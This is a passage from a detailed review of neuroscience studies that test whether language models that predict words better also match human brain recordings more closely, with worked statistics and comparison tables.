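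### Why both studies can be right

In the audiobook data, training raised the brain score by 0.015 for GloVe, 0.031 for the LSTM, 0.045 for GPT-2 and 0.044 for BERT. Caucheteux and King also found that networks match the brain better after learning to predict words, though both studies found exceptions. The main difference between the studies is that Caucheteux and King compared versions of one design, while the audiobook study compared several designs.

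Model designs differ in their brain scores even before training. Among the four-layer models in the audiobook study, the untrained LSTM scored 0.016 higher than the untrained GPT-2. GPT-2 gained about 0.014 more from training, so the two trained models scored nearly the same. Two designs can therefore have similar brain scores even if one predicts words much better.

Combining models of different designs can weaken the correlation between word prediction and brain score. Suppose three models of design A have perplexities of 80, 60 and 40 and brain scores of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. Three models of design B have perplexities of 60, 45 and 30 and brain scores of 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. Within each design, the correlation is perfect. Across all six models, it is only 0.20, because design B's models predict words better on average but have lower brain scores.

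Differences between model designs can also create a correlation, as including GloVe and word2vec did in the retest of the 2021 data. A correlation across models with different designs can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which ones the researcher includes.

### Perplexities from different models are hard to compare

The 2021 study had the further problem that its models divided text into tokens in different ways. Perplexity is an average per token, so a model that uses more tokens for the same text spreads its errors more thinly. To compare two models fairly, we can convert their perplexities to a common unit:

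perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(tokens / words)

For example, model A might use one token per word on a 100-word text and have a perplexity of 40, while model B splits some of the words, uses 130 tokens and has a perplexity of 20. Model B's perplexity per word is 20^1.3, or about 49, so it predicts the text worse than model A despite its lower perplexity per token. Dividing the total bits of surprise by the number of characters also makes the models comparable, because the characters are the same for every model.

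Both 2022 studies avoided this problem by giving all their models the same vocabulary. Different tokens therefore cannot explain why perplexity failed to predict brain scores in the audiobook study, but other differences remain:

- **The training task.** Filling in a masked word is easier than predicting the next one, so BERT's perplexity is not on the same scale as GPT-2's. The same applies to accuracy in Caucheteux and King's study, where half of the models learned to fill in masked words.
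- **The test text.** A model that has read only Wikipedia may do badly on novels because the style is unfamiliar. If the participants are listening to a novel, that weakness could matter for the brain score, but it says little about how good the model is at prediction in general.
- **Later training.** Developers often train a finished model further so that it follows instructions, which can make its next-word predictions worse.

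The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025) lists the prediction error of several newer models on one set of sentences, measured as average surprise per token (lower is better). LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) has an error of 4.88, and Alpaca, the same model after training on instructions, has an error of 5.38. GPT-2 with 774 million parameters has an error of 5.27, so by this measure it predicts words better than Alpaca, which is nine times its size. The instruction-trained version of Gemma with 7 billion parameters has the highest error in the list, at 5.95. Few researchers would take this to mean that Gemma knows less about language than GPT-2.

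A fair test would measure each model's surprisal per character on the text that the participants read or heard. It would allow each design a different baseline brain score and check whether, among models of the same design, better prediction goes with a higher score. This requires several models of each design, which is one reason researchers now often use families of models that differ only in size or amount of training.

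### Six fMRI datasets with one method

If brain scores rise with word prediction, contextual models should clearly outscore static embeddings, which predict words badly. Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, measured this advantage in six fMRI datasets, all analysed in the same way. The 74 participants read single sentences, read stories or listened to stories. One source is Pereira2018, so the data partly overlap with those of the 2021 study.

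Fodor used an encoding model and the similarity-based method that Schrimpf and colleagues had used as a check. Every language model matched every dataset to some extent. Transformers usually did better than static embeddings, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets. In the full preprint, Fodor and Suzuki add that this advantage was unrelated to model size or complexity. They suggest that earlier studies may have found large differences between models because of the methods they used.

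This analysis does not relate brain scores to perplexity, so it can't confirm or refute the correlation. It makes a strong correlation less likely, because larger transformers generally predict words better but had no consistent advantage here.

Fodor's handling of autocorrelation leaves some doubt about the scores. Fodor cut the stories into sentences, estimated one brain response for each, and used different sentences for training and testing. Pereira2018 already has one response per sentence, yet scores on it still depended heavily on whether sentences from the same passage could appear in both the training and test sets. Estimating responses by sentence is therefore not enough unless the split also keeps neighbouring sentences together. The similarity-based method doesn't split the data, but neighbouring sentences can inflate its scores too.

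Another approach is to choose sentences on which models are likely to differ, as Schrimpf and colleagues had recommended. In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, researchers scanned 30 people who read 108 sentences four times each, and kept only the voxels that responded consistently to the repetitions. The models poorly reflected how word order changes the brain's response to a sentence. Contextual models can use word order, unlike static embeddings, so this result is consistent with their modest advantage in the six datasets.

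### Word-by-word surprise and a review of recent studies

Researchers can also try to predict brain responses from a model's surprisal instead of the hundreds of activations it produces for each word. Surprisal is a single number per word, and it is higher when the model gave that word a lower probability. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2026) tested 17 models from three families on two fMRI datasets. Models that gave the actual words higher probabilities produced surprisal values that fitted the brain responses worse.

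This is the reverse of the 2021 relationship, but the two results don't contradict each other. As a model gets better at predicting words, its predictions can become less like people's, because it assigns high probability to some words that human readers don't expect. Its surprisal then becomes a poorer guide to human reading difficulty, but its activations could still contain more of the information that the brain represents.

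López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. They asked whether the studies support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as AI models improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality. If brains represent the same reality, better models should also become more similar to brains.

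López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the match with the brain tends to increase with a model's size and performance, but that neither size nor word prediction fully explains it. Several studies they cite found that larger models match the brain better, while one found that this advantage shrank or reversed after the researchers accounted for the larger models' greater number of activations. The review counts this mixed evidence as support for the hypothesis overall, which is generous. It is also qualitative, and five of its 25 studies use Pereira2018, so it is not an independent test of the correlation.

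### Why did none of 146 comparisons pass?

The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, published in May. Jia argues that a positive brain score is too weak a basis for saying that a model and the brain process language alike, and sets four tests:

1. The model's activations must predict held-out brain responses better than simple features of the stimulus and better than the best of several controls.
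2. The pattern of the model's scores across electrodes or sensors must resemble the pattern found by comparing parts of the brain with one another.
3. Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as surprisal or sentence boundaries, must harm the predictions it should affect more than it harms others.
4. The model's score must reach a set fraction of the reliability of the brain recordings.

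A comparison must pass all four tests, beat the controls throughout and give consistent results across recordings.

The data come from 30 people in three datasets. Ten watched films while electrodes inside the skull recorded their brain activity, nine are from the Podcast ECoG dataset, and eleven listened to stories during MEG. Jia held out blocks of time and tested six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed any of the four tests.

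The first test has a more basic problem. Only 35 of its 414 comparisons had a positive raw score, before Jia applied any control. In the other 379, the regression's predictions had no positive correlation with the recorded responses. If the activations were unrelated to the brain, we would expect about half the scores, or 207, to be positive. Many of the comparisons share the same recordings, with 378 coming from the MEG dataset, so they could all have come out negative together by chance. But something in the analysis may also have pushed the scores down.

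One possible cause is a known artifact of cross-validation. When the responses in a held-out block are above average, the remaining data are below average. A regression with no useful features then predicts slightly below the overall average for that block, and slightly above it for blocks with below-average responses. If researchers pool the predictions from all the blocks before correlating them with the data, the correlation is negative.

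Because the scores are so low, a model can beat the baseline without predicting brain responses. The model did better than the simple stimulus features in 196 comparisons, but only 35 scores were positive. In at least 161 of those comparisons, therefore, the model did not predict the brain at all and was only less wrong than the baseline.

The controls are also demanding. They include random features, time-shifted activations, activations from the wrong layer, and activations that the model produced from shuffled or reversed text. Several of these still contain a lot of information about the words, so the original activations may contain information about language even if they do worse than a control. Jia acknowledges that the controls can remove some genuine effects of language.

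Taking the best of several noisy control scores makes the test even harder to pass. If eight controls have scores with the same mean and independent noise, the highest score is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above that mean. A model with a small real advantage would often score below the best control.

Jia checked that the procedure can detect a signal. The procedure found reliable patterns in repeated brain recordings, responses to the start of words and to loudness, and an artificial signal that Jia added. These checks rule out a complete failure, but they don't show that the procedure can recover an ordinary brain score from a language model's activations. Reproducing a published score on the Podcast recordings would have been a more relevant check.

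A month later, Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, analysed the same three datasets with eight models and got a more positive result. Positive scores were widespread, and 67 of 432 comparisons in the two datasets with implanted electrodes beat all the controls. The May analysis included only 36 comparisons from those two datasets, out of 414, so the results may differ partly because of the recordings as well as the analysis.

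The 67 successes are still not strong evidence for the models. If a model, eight controls and a baseline were all equally good, the model would score highest about one time in ten, which would give about 43 successes out of 432 by chance. Jia also reports that the models' advantage over the controls was not consistent when averaged by participant. Even so, the follow-up makes it hard to treat the May result as a finding about language models in general.

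Neither of Jia's papers tests whether models that predict words better have higher brain scores. They address the more basic question of what a positive brain score means. Their small models come from only three families.

### The studies compared

| Study | Recordings | Models | Measure of word prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucheteux and King | 100 people (fMRI) and 95 (MEG), 400 sentences | 36 small transformers at about 100 stages of training | top-1 accuracy | correlations of 0.57 (fMRI) and 0.77 (MEG); lower brain scores in the most accurate models |
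| Pasquiou and colleagues | 51 people (fMRI), 1.5 hours of audiobook | LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT with 1 to 4 layers | perplexity | no clear relationship across designs; deeper models better at both within a design |
| Fodor and Suzuki | 74 people, six fMRI datasets | static embeddings and transformers | none | modest advantage for transformers, unrelated to size |
| *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* | 30 people (fMRI), 108 sentences | several language models | none | poor match for the effects of word order |
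| *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* | two fMRI datasets | 17 models from three families | probability of each word | surprisal from better predictors fits the brain worse |
| López-Cardona and colleagues | review of 25 fMRI studies | various | various | match tends to rise with size and performance, but word prediction does not fully explain it |
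| Jia (May 2026) | 30 people, three ECoG or MEG datasets | 6 small models | none | 0 of 146 comparisons passed; 35 of 414 raw scores positive |
| Jia (June 2026) | the same three datasets | 8 small models | none | 67 of 432 comparisons beat all controls |

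## Does the match keep improving as models grow and train longer?

Models from one family differ mainly in size or amount of training, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing models with different designs. In long recordings, larger models usually score higher, but the gain from each tenfold increase in size is small and can stop at the largest sizes. Brain scores rise steeply early in training and level off after a few billion tokens, while word prediction keeps improving.

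### Larger models and long recordings

In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. They fitted the regressions on roughly 95 stories per person and tested them on three other stories, which the participants heard five or ten times to reduce the noise. The main comparison used six versions of OPT, a family of unidirectional transformers with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion).

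Averaged over the whole cortex, a tenfold increase in model size raised the brain score by about 4.4%, so a model scoring 0.100 would rise to about 0.104. Scores stopped rising at around 30 billion parameters, after a total gain of about 15%, or 6% per tenfold increase. The 4.4% figure is probably lower because it includes the plateau. Adding brain data had a much larger effect, with ten times as many training stories raising the smallest model's score by 122%.

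In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) looked at perplexity as well as size in 28 models from eight families, with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters, all trained only to predict the next word. They averaged the brain responses of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, which removes much of the noise, and held out one 10-minute run at a time. They also gave the models HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text.

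| Correlation of brain score with | All 28 models | The 10 models above 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm) | 0.95 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Perplexity | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| HellaSwag score | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The negative correlations with perplexity are strong evidence for the 2021 claim because they come from finished models and unbroken test runs. The audiobook study by Pasquiou and colleagues had found no clear relationship between perplexity and the match to brain responses. Its contextual models had at most four layers, so they covered a much narrower range of ability, and the study did not average participants' responses before fitting.

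The ten largest models are too few to establish that perplexity predicts the brain score better than size does. Fisher's transformation gives a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.97 for the strength of the perplexity correlation and −0.41 to 0.78 for size, so the intervals overlap. HellaSwag scores also predict the brain score about as well as perplexity does. Newer families such as Mistral and Qwen outperform OPT models of similar size on many tests, and any of these improvements could be raising the brain score.

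Model size made the most difference in the angular gyrus, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier note that these areas contribute to high-level comprehension but are not specific to language. The three datasets from 2021 cover only the language network, so both the original study and the retest could have missed much of this effect.

The trend also appears in ECoG recordings. Researchers tested 20 models from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, on 160 electrodes in patients who listened to the 30-minute podcast in Zada and colleagues' dataset. They calculated brain scores on held-out, continuous tenths of the podcast and perplexity on its transcript, so both measures refer to the same text. Larger models had lower perplexity and higher brain scores up to about 7 billion parameters. Beyond that, perplexity kept falling but brain scores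 did not rise.

Four of these models, from the GPT-Neo family, were trained on the same collection of text and ranged from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Each of the three larger ones matched brain responses better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes, so differences in training text can't explain the whole trend.

### Larger models give the regression more features

A larger model usually has more activations per token. These can capture more of the brain's response, but they also give the regression more weights to estimate from the same noisy data. Antonello and colleagues attribute their plateau to the difficulty of estimating these extra weights. Their regression used four copies of each activation, at different delays, and about 33,000 measurements per voxel.

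For ordinary least squares, a standard formula gives the average extra error on new data that comes from estimating the weights:

extra squared error = σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of features and n is the number of measurements. The formula assumes independent measurements and independent, normally distributed features. For five of the OPT models, it gives:

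| OPT model | Activations per token | Features with four delays | Extra error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 768 | 3,072 | 0.1 |
| 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 | 1.6 |
| 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 | 6.6 |
| 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 | more features than measurements |
| 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 | more features than measurements |

Antonello and colleagues used ridge regression, which keeps the error far below these values, but the problem still grows with the number of features. Scores peaked with the 30-billion-parameter model, the largest OPT model with fewer features than measurements.

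But the match can keep improving with model size even when there are more features than measurements. In the *Little Prince* data, eight training runs give about 2,200 measurements, while Mistral 7B has 4,096 activations per token. Mistral still scored higher than smaller models with fewer features. Averaging the responses of 49 people probably helped, because overfitting does less damage when there is less noise.

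More features can also raise a score without capturing more about language. As a baseline, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier gave every word a fixed random vector. Vectors of 1,024 numbers predicted brain responses better than vectors of 300, although neither contained any information about meaning. With more numbers per word, the regression can learn separate responses to more of the recurring words in the story. This could explain part of the advantage of large language models.

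One way to control for this is to reduce every model to the same number of features. The ECoG study of 20 models did this with principal component analysis, which combines the activations into a smaller set of features that keeps as much of their variation as possible. With 50 features per model and an ordinary least squares fit, all the scores fell, but larger models still scored higher.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found the opposite with another method. They tested each Pythia model with a version of the localizer that neuroscientists use on people, and kept the 128 units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with nonwords. The average brain score fell as models grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Keeping 1,024 or 4,096 units barely changed the ranking of the models. They concluded that model size does not reliably predict brain score when the same number of units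 is used for each model.

The two methods discard different information. Each of the 50 combined features can draw on every activation in a layer, whereas 128 separate units contain only what those units represent. If a large model spreads the same information over more units, selecting a fixed number of them puts it at a disadvantage. The recordings also differ, since AlKhamissi and colleagues mostly used short sentences and passages. Trying both methods on the same recordings would help separate these explanations.

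In the *Little Prince* recordings, small models predicted both brain hemispheres about equally well, while large ones predicted the left better, which fits its larger role in language. Among untrained models, this difference did not grow with size, even though larger models gained as many extra features as their trained counterparts. The number of features therefore can't easily explain why the left hemisphere's advantage grows, though it may still account for part of the overall improvement in prediction.

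### Can size help without better word prediction?

*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* compares models using far fewer features. The recordings come from 50 people who read five science articles in an fMRI scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. The models range from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to LLaMA with 65 billion.

The researchers used attention weights instead of activations. These weights set how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. For each pair of words in a sentence, the researchers used the weights to predict the fMRI signal when a reader's eyes jumped back from the later word to the earlier one. Each attention head has its own weights and supplied one feature. This gave 12 to 64 features for 7,388 word pairs, so overfitting was much less of a concern, although the number of features still grew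 with model size.

Brain scores rose with model size, with no sign of a plateau at 65 billion parameters. Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA trained on instructions or conversations, scored the same as the original models of equal size. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, of people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

The word-prediction figures make it harder to credit these gains to better prediction. In the study's supplement, the average surprise per token is 4.876 for LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and 4.873 for the 13-billion version. The two models predicted the articles' words almost equally well, but the larger one predicted brain responses better. Alpaca with 7 billion parameters predicted brain responses as well as LLaMA of the same size, although it predicted words less well. In these comparisons, the brain score varied with size and the number of attention heads rather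 than with word prediction.

The difference between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, though, was significant only after the researchers removed patterns that all the models share, such as attending to the word immediately before. They also measured word prediction on single sentences, which may hide a larger model's advantage in using long contexts.

In the commentary *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (2025), Nastase, one of the paper's peer reviewers, also highlights the findings that size helped and instruction tuning did not. However, *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023), which tested 25 models on three datasets, had reported that instruction tuning improves the match. Hadidi and colleagues list it among the studies that used shuffled splits, so its result needs retesting with whole passages and stories held out.

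### How much text does a model need?

Hosseini and colleagues trained four copies of a small GPT-2, one each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They chose 100 million because estimates of how many words children hear by age ten go up to about that number. They then calculated the models' brain scores on Pereira2018.

The score rose with the amount of training text, but the model trained on 100 million words did about as well as the standard GPT-2 (p = 0.99 for the difference). The models trained on 1 million and 10 million words scored significantly lower. Hosseini and colleagues took this as an answer to the common objection that language models are poor models of human language because they need far more text than any child does.

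The comparison with a child applies only to the amount of distinct text, because the 100-million-word model went through its training text repeatedly and processed about 1.9 billion tokens. A bidirectional model trained on the same 100 million words still scored below its fully trained counterpart.

In a second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues tracked one GPT-2 as it trained on a 9-billion-token dataset. They calculated its brain score at six points, from before training to about ten passes through the dataset. The score levelled off after roughly 1 billion tokens and fell slightly at the end. In both experiments, brain scores rose as perplexity fell to a certain level, then stopped rising.

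This supports the 2021 correlation within a single design, but only over the early part of training and with very few data points. Hosseini and colleagues also fitted ordinary least squares to the last word of each sentence, as in 2021, and Hadidi and colleagues list the study among those that used shuffled splits. So part of the rise during training could come from activations becoming better at identifying which passage a sentence comes from.

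### Eight models followed through training

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated this kind of test with stricter splits and far more checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They tested 34 checkpoints of each model, covering up to about 300 billion tokens of training.

Besides the three datasets from 2021, the analysis includes fMRI recordings of five people reading 1,000 separate six-word sentences, and of five people listening to two stories from a collection called Narratives. AlKhamissi and colleagues used ridge regression and tested it on topics or stories absent from the training data, except for Narratives. Two stories were too few for the usual cross-validation, so the researchers cut them into segments and held some out. This meant a test segment could come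 from the same story as the training data.

They also required a score to fall when the model received random tokens instead of the real text. The regression met this requirement best. They rejected centered kernel alignment, a popular similarity measure, because it gave random tokens about the same score as real sentences and gave untrained models a higher score than trained ones.

With this stricter scoring, brain scores stayed near their untrained level for the first 128 million tokens. They then rose sharply, peaked at 2 to 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or declined after that. The pattern was similar across model sizes. On Pereira2018, scores in an early visual area barely changed during training, which suggests that the rise is related to language rather than to a general improvement in predicting brain activity.

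Brain score and word prediction correlated strongly up to about 2 billion training tokens and only weakly afterwards. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that models outgrow the human language network once they predict words better than people do. This fits the late decline in brain score that Caucheteux and King saw in their most accurate models.

The levelling off could also be due to limits in the recordings. Hosseini and colleagues had pointed out that each fMRI voxel averages the activity of a few hundred thousand nerve cells over several seconds, which could hide later improvements. Some of the datasets may also be too small or noisy to distinguish a good model from a better one.

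AlKhamissi and colleagues' method of averaging the datasets adds to this doubt. They divide each score by its noise ceiling before averaging, and their ceilings for the two Pereira2018 experiments are only 0.086 and 0.144. They report scores for each dataset for SmolLM2, a model from another family. At its first checkpoint, its normalised score was 1.00 on Pereira2018 and 0.04 on Narratives, so Pereira2018 contributed 40% of the five-dataset average and Narratives less than 2%. Its Pereira2018 score later reached 1.14, which suggests that the ceiling is too low.

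If the Pythia averages have a similar make-up, we can learn very little from them about long stories, where the other studies found that larger models do better. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on *The Little Prince* and found that its brain score improved as training proceeded. Word prediction and brain score could therefore stay correlated for longer in story recordings than in these averages.

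### Grammar and knowledge of the world

AlKhamissi and colleagues also asked which abilities develop at the same time as the brain score. They distinguish formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules) from functional competence (the ability to use language to reason about the world). They measured formal competence with two collections of grammar tests. The larger, BLiMP, has 67 tasks of 1,000 sentence pairs each, and a model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They measured functional competence with six tests of science knowledge, social and physical reasoning, and common sense.

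Grammar scores levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, close to when brain scores did. Scores on the other tests started to rise later and kept rising. In the five larger models, grammar scores predicted brain scores significantly better than functional scores did (p < 0.002). AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language, while other brain systems handle knowledge and reasoning.

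The p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from comparing results across ten rounds of cross-validation, which are far from independent because they reuse the same five models and their checkpoints. The test gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/2¹⁰ (just under 0.002), whenever grammar does better in all ten rounds.

The timing could also have other explanations. Anything that improves quickly and then levels off at around 4 billion tokens will follow the brain score closely, even if the two are unrelated. Knowledge of word meanings might develop on a similar schedule. Kauf and colleagues found that word meanings contribute more than word order to the match on Pereira2018. To show that grammar in particular matters, researchers would need models that learn grammar and word meanings at different times.

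### Better prediction, worse fit to reading times

Larger models do worse when researchers use their word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models on two sets of reading times. Within each family, every improvement in perplexity came with a poorer fit. Earlier work had shown the same for GPT-2.

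Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to particular kinds of words. The reading times predicted from larger models were too short for names and too long for function words such as conjunctions. A model that has memorised many texts might give "Meitner" a probability of 0.9 after "the physicist Lise", which is a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. A smaller model might give it 0.05, or 4.3 bits. The smaller model's surprisal predicts reading time better here because many readers don't know the name and slow down.

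The amount of training seems to be the main cause. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) varied model size and amount of training separately and found that most models of current size fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw the correlation between brain score and word prediction weaken at about the same point, but the two effects may have different causes.

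The evidence is mixed. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) concludes that models whose predictions resemble n-gram statistics (counts of short word sequences) fit reading times best. It notes that the first studies of this kind found better fits from more powerful models. Later studies found that word frequency helps predict reading times even when the regression already includes a model's surprisal. Adding the frequencies of words and word pairs helps more as models get better, perhaps because their surprisal no longer captures that information.

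In the 2021 study, models that predicted words better also fitted reading times better. AlKhamissi and colleagues used reading times for the same stories and found that the fit got worse later in training. The main difference is what each analysis took from the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues correlated reading times directly with surprisal, while Schrimpf and colleagues fitted a regression to the activations in the last layer:

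surprisal: reading time ≈ a + b × surprisal

activations: reading time ≈ a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

A regression on surprisal alone can adjust only the overall level and scale of the surprisal values. If a model's surprisal is too low for "Meitner" and too high for "although", no such adjustment can correct both errors. A regression on activations estimates hundreds or thousands of weights from human data, so it can use activations that reflect a word's length or frequency and ignore those that made a memorised name easy to predict. A large model's activations can therefore fit human responses better even as its probabilities become less like people's.

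*Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* fitted a regression to the attention weights of LLaMA models and found that larger models were better at predicting where readers' eyes would jump back to an earlier word. This is also a measure of reading behaviour, so the effect of model size depends heavily on which measure is used.

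## Would a real correlation show that the brain predicts words?

Even a strong correlation between word prediction and brain score would not show that the brain predicts words. Learning to predict words can give a model features useful for many language tasks, and the brain may need the same features for other reasons. Researchers have also lowered models' brain scores while leaving their word prediction about the same, so predicting words well does not guarantee a close match to brain responses.

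### From the correlation to the brain

Suppose the correlation holds in every dataset. The argument of the 2021 study then has three steps:

1. Models that learn to predict words develop certain features, such as a word's part of speech or the topic of a passage.
2. Those features predict brain activity, and they do so more accurately in models that predict words better.
3. The brain is therefore optimised to predict words as well.

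The first two steps are findings about models and recordings. The third is a claim about why the brain has its features, and it depends on the further premise that only a system optimised for prediction would develop them. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth reject this premise in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* They accept that if the brain represents a feature, a model with that feature should fit the brain better, all else being equal. But the 2021 argument reverses this inference, going from the fact that the best-fitting models predict words to the conclusion that the brain does too.

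They give an analogy from signal processing. Engineers can estimate which frequencies a signal contains by fitting a model that predicts each value from earlier ones. This works well, but it does not make frequency analysis a kind of prediction, because other methods give the same answer.

How much the correlation supports the third step depends on how likely it would be otherwise:

odds after = odds before × P(correlation | brain optimised to predict words) / P(correlation | brain optimised for something else)

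Suppose the brain is equally likely to be optimised to predict words or not, and the correlation has a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. Finding the correlation would then raise the probability that the brain is optimised to predict words only from 50% to 53%. If the 0.8 were 0.1, the probability would rise to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the correlation is weak evidence if alternative explanations make it almost as likely.

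"The brain predicts words" can also mean several things:

- Brain activity contains information that would help to predict the next word.
- People's brains anticipate words before they hear or read them.
- Predicting words is the goal that shaped the language system, through learning or evolution.

Brain scores relate most directly to the weakest claim, that the brain has information about upcoming words. Any system that understands language has this information, because the topic and grammar of a sentence limit what can come next. The 2021 study argued that prediction is the goal that shaped the language system, which is much harder to test.

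Bidirectional models such as BERT are another reason for caution. They are not trained to predict the next word from the preceding text alone, but unidirectional models did not consistently outscore them in the retest of the 2021 data. If learning to predict the next word were what makes a model resemble the brain, we would expect the unidirectional models to score higher.

### Features that are useful for many tasks

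Antonello and Huth propose that predicting words is just one way to discover useful features of language. To guess the next word, a model has to learn about parts of speech, topics and which person a pronoun refers to. The same features help with translating, summarising and answering questions, which is why engineers often adapt a language model for these tasks instead of training a new one. If brain responses reflect such features, a model that predicts words well will match them even if the brain uses the features for something other than prediction.

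To test this, they used fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about 5 hours of podcast stories. The participants heard a separate test story five times, and the researchers averaged the responses to reduce noise. They compared 97 sets of features from static embeddings, unidirectional and bidirectional language models, translation models, and systems that label words or phrases, for example by part of speech.

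They scored word prediction by fitting a linear regression from each set of features to the GloVe vector of the next word and converting the result into a perplexity. Sets that predicted words better had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.847, far stronger than the 0.44 in the 2021 study. Shuffling cannot explain this correlation because the test story was not in the training data. However, the 97 sets vary much more widely than finished language models do, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

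Antonello and Huth then measured how general each set of features is, meaning how well it predicts the other sets:

1. They trained a linear network to predict feature set A from GloVe vectors, forcing all the information through a bottleneck of 20 numbers. Those 20 numbers keep what matters most for A. The small bottleneck also stops large models from winning simply because they have more features.
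2. They trained linear decoders to predict each of the other sets from the same 20 numbers.
3. For each target, they compared the decoders in pairs. If the one based on A had a smaller error than the one based on B for 75% of the test samples, A received a score of 0.75/0.25, or 3, against B.
4. They averaged these scores over all opponents and all targets.

| Measure compared with brain score | Correlation |
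|---|---|
| Word prediction | 0.847 |
| Generality | 0.864 |
| Prediction of features from an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

Generality did slightly better than word prediction, but the difference was not significant. The last row is a deliberately absurd example. By the 2021 study's reasoning, the correlation of 0.780 would suggest that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, although none of the participants spoke fluent German. A more sensible explanation is that features containing many kinds of linguistic information predict both brain responses and the internal representations of a translation model well.

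These results do not show that generality is the real cause, and Antonello and Huth say so. One way to compare the two explanations is a partial correlation, which measures how closely brain score (b) follows word prediction (p) among feature sets of equal generality (g):

r(b, p given g) = (r_bp − r_bg × r_pg) / √((1 − r_bg²)(1 − r_pg²))

The paper reports a high correlation between word prediction and generality but gives no figure in its main text. If it were 0.90, the partial correlation with brain score would be 0.32 for word prediction and 0.44 for generality, which favours generality. But if the correlation between word prediction and brain score were 0.88 instead of 0.847, the order would reverse, with 0.47 for word prediction and 0.35 for generality. A difference of 0.03 is well within the margin of error for 97 points. Comparing existing models can hardly separate two explanations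 that overlap this much.

The generality score also depends on which models are in the collection. The 97 sets come from 14 models, so many must be different layers of the same network. Many of the targets for a GPT-2 layer are therefore similar to it, which could raise its score without making it more useful for language in general. This objection applies less to the translation result because its target comes from a different kind of model.

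### Does the GLUE result rule this out?

In a 2021 study, models' performance on the GLUE language tasks did not correlate with their brain scores. If generally useful features explain why models match brain responses, we might expect models that do well on a range of language tasks to have high brain scores too. At first glance, then, the GLUE result supports word prediction as the explanation over generally useful features.

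But GLUE scores and generality measure different things. A GLUE task requires one judgement about a sentence or pair of sentences, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model can do well if a single direction in its activations separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whatever else the activations contain. Generality is how well a set of features predicts hundreds of other features over the course of a text.

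Suppose one of a model's 768 activations perfectly indicates whether a sentence is grammatical, and the other 767 are noise. A linear readout of this model would score perfectly on the grammar task. The model would still have a low generality score, because one activation predicts very little of what other models represent. It would probably also have a low brain score, because a voxel's response to a story depends on many properties of the text, and nearly all the sentences in a story are grammatical.

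The reverse can also happen. Features may describe word meanings and topics in detail but lack a comparison that a task needs, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The linear readout used in 2021 could not compute that comparison from the features.

The GLUE result is therefore evidence against one version of the alternative, in which any improvement on language tasks brings a model closer to the brain. It is much weaker evidence on whether broadly informative features explain the match. The two studies also used different models, recordings and ways of splitting the data. A fairer test would calculate GLUE scores, generality and word prediction for the same models and compare all three with the same brain recordings.

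### The layers that predict words best

Within GPT-2, word prediction improves almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but Antonello and Huth found that brain scores peak 60 to 80% of the way through the network and then fall sharply.

The last layer could still be the best match for a few areas that specialise in prediction, even if its average is lower. To check, the researchers fitted one regression to layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2, which had the highest brain score, one to layer 12, the last, and one to both together. The variance that only layer 12 explains is:

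unique to layer 12 = R²(both) − R²(layer 9)

This was slightly negative on average because the extra features added more noise than information. They found no significant unique contribution from layer 12 anywhere in the cortex.

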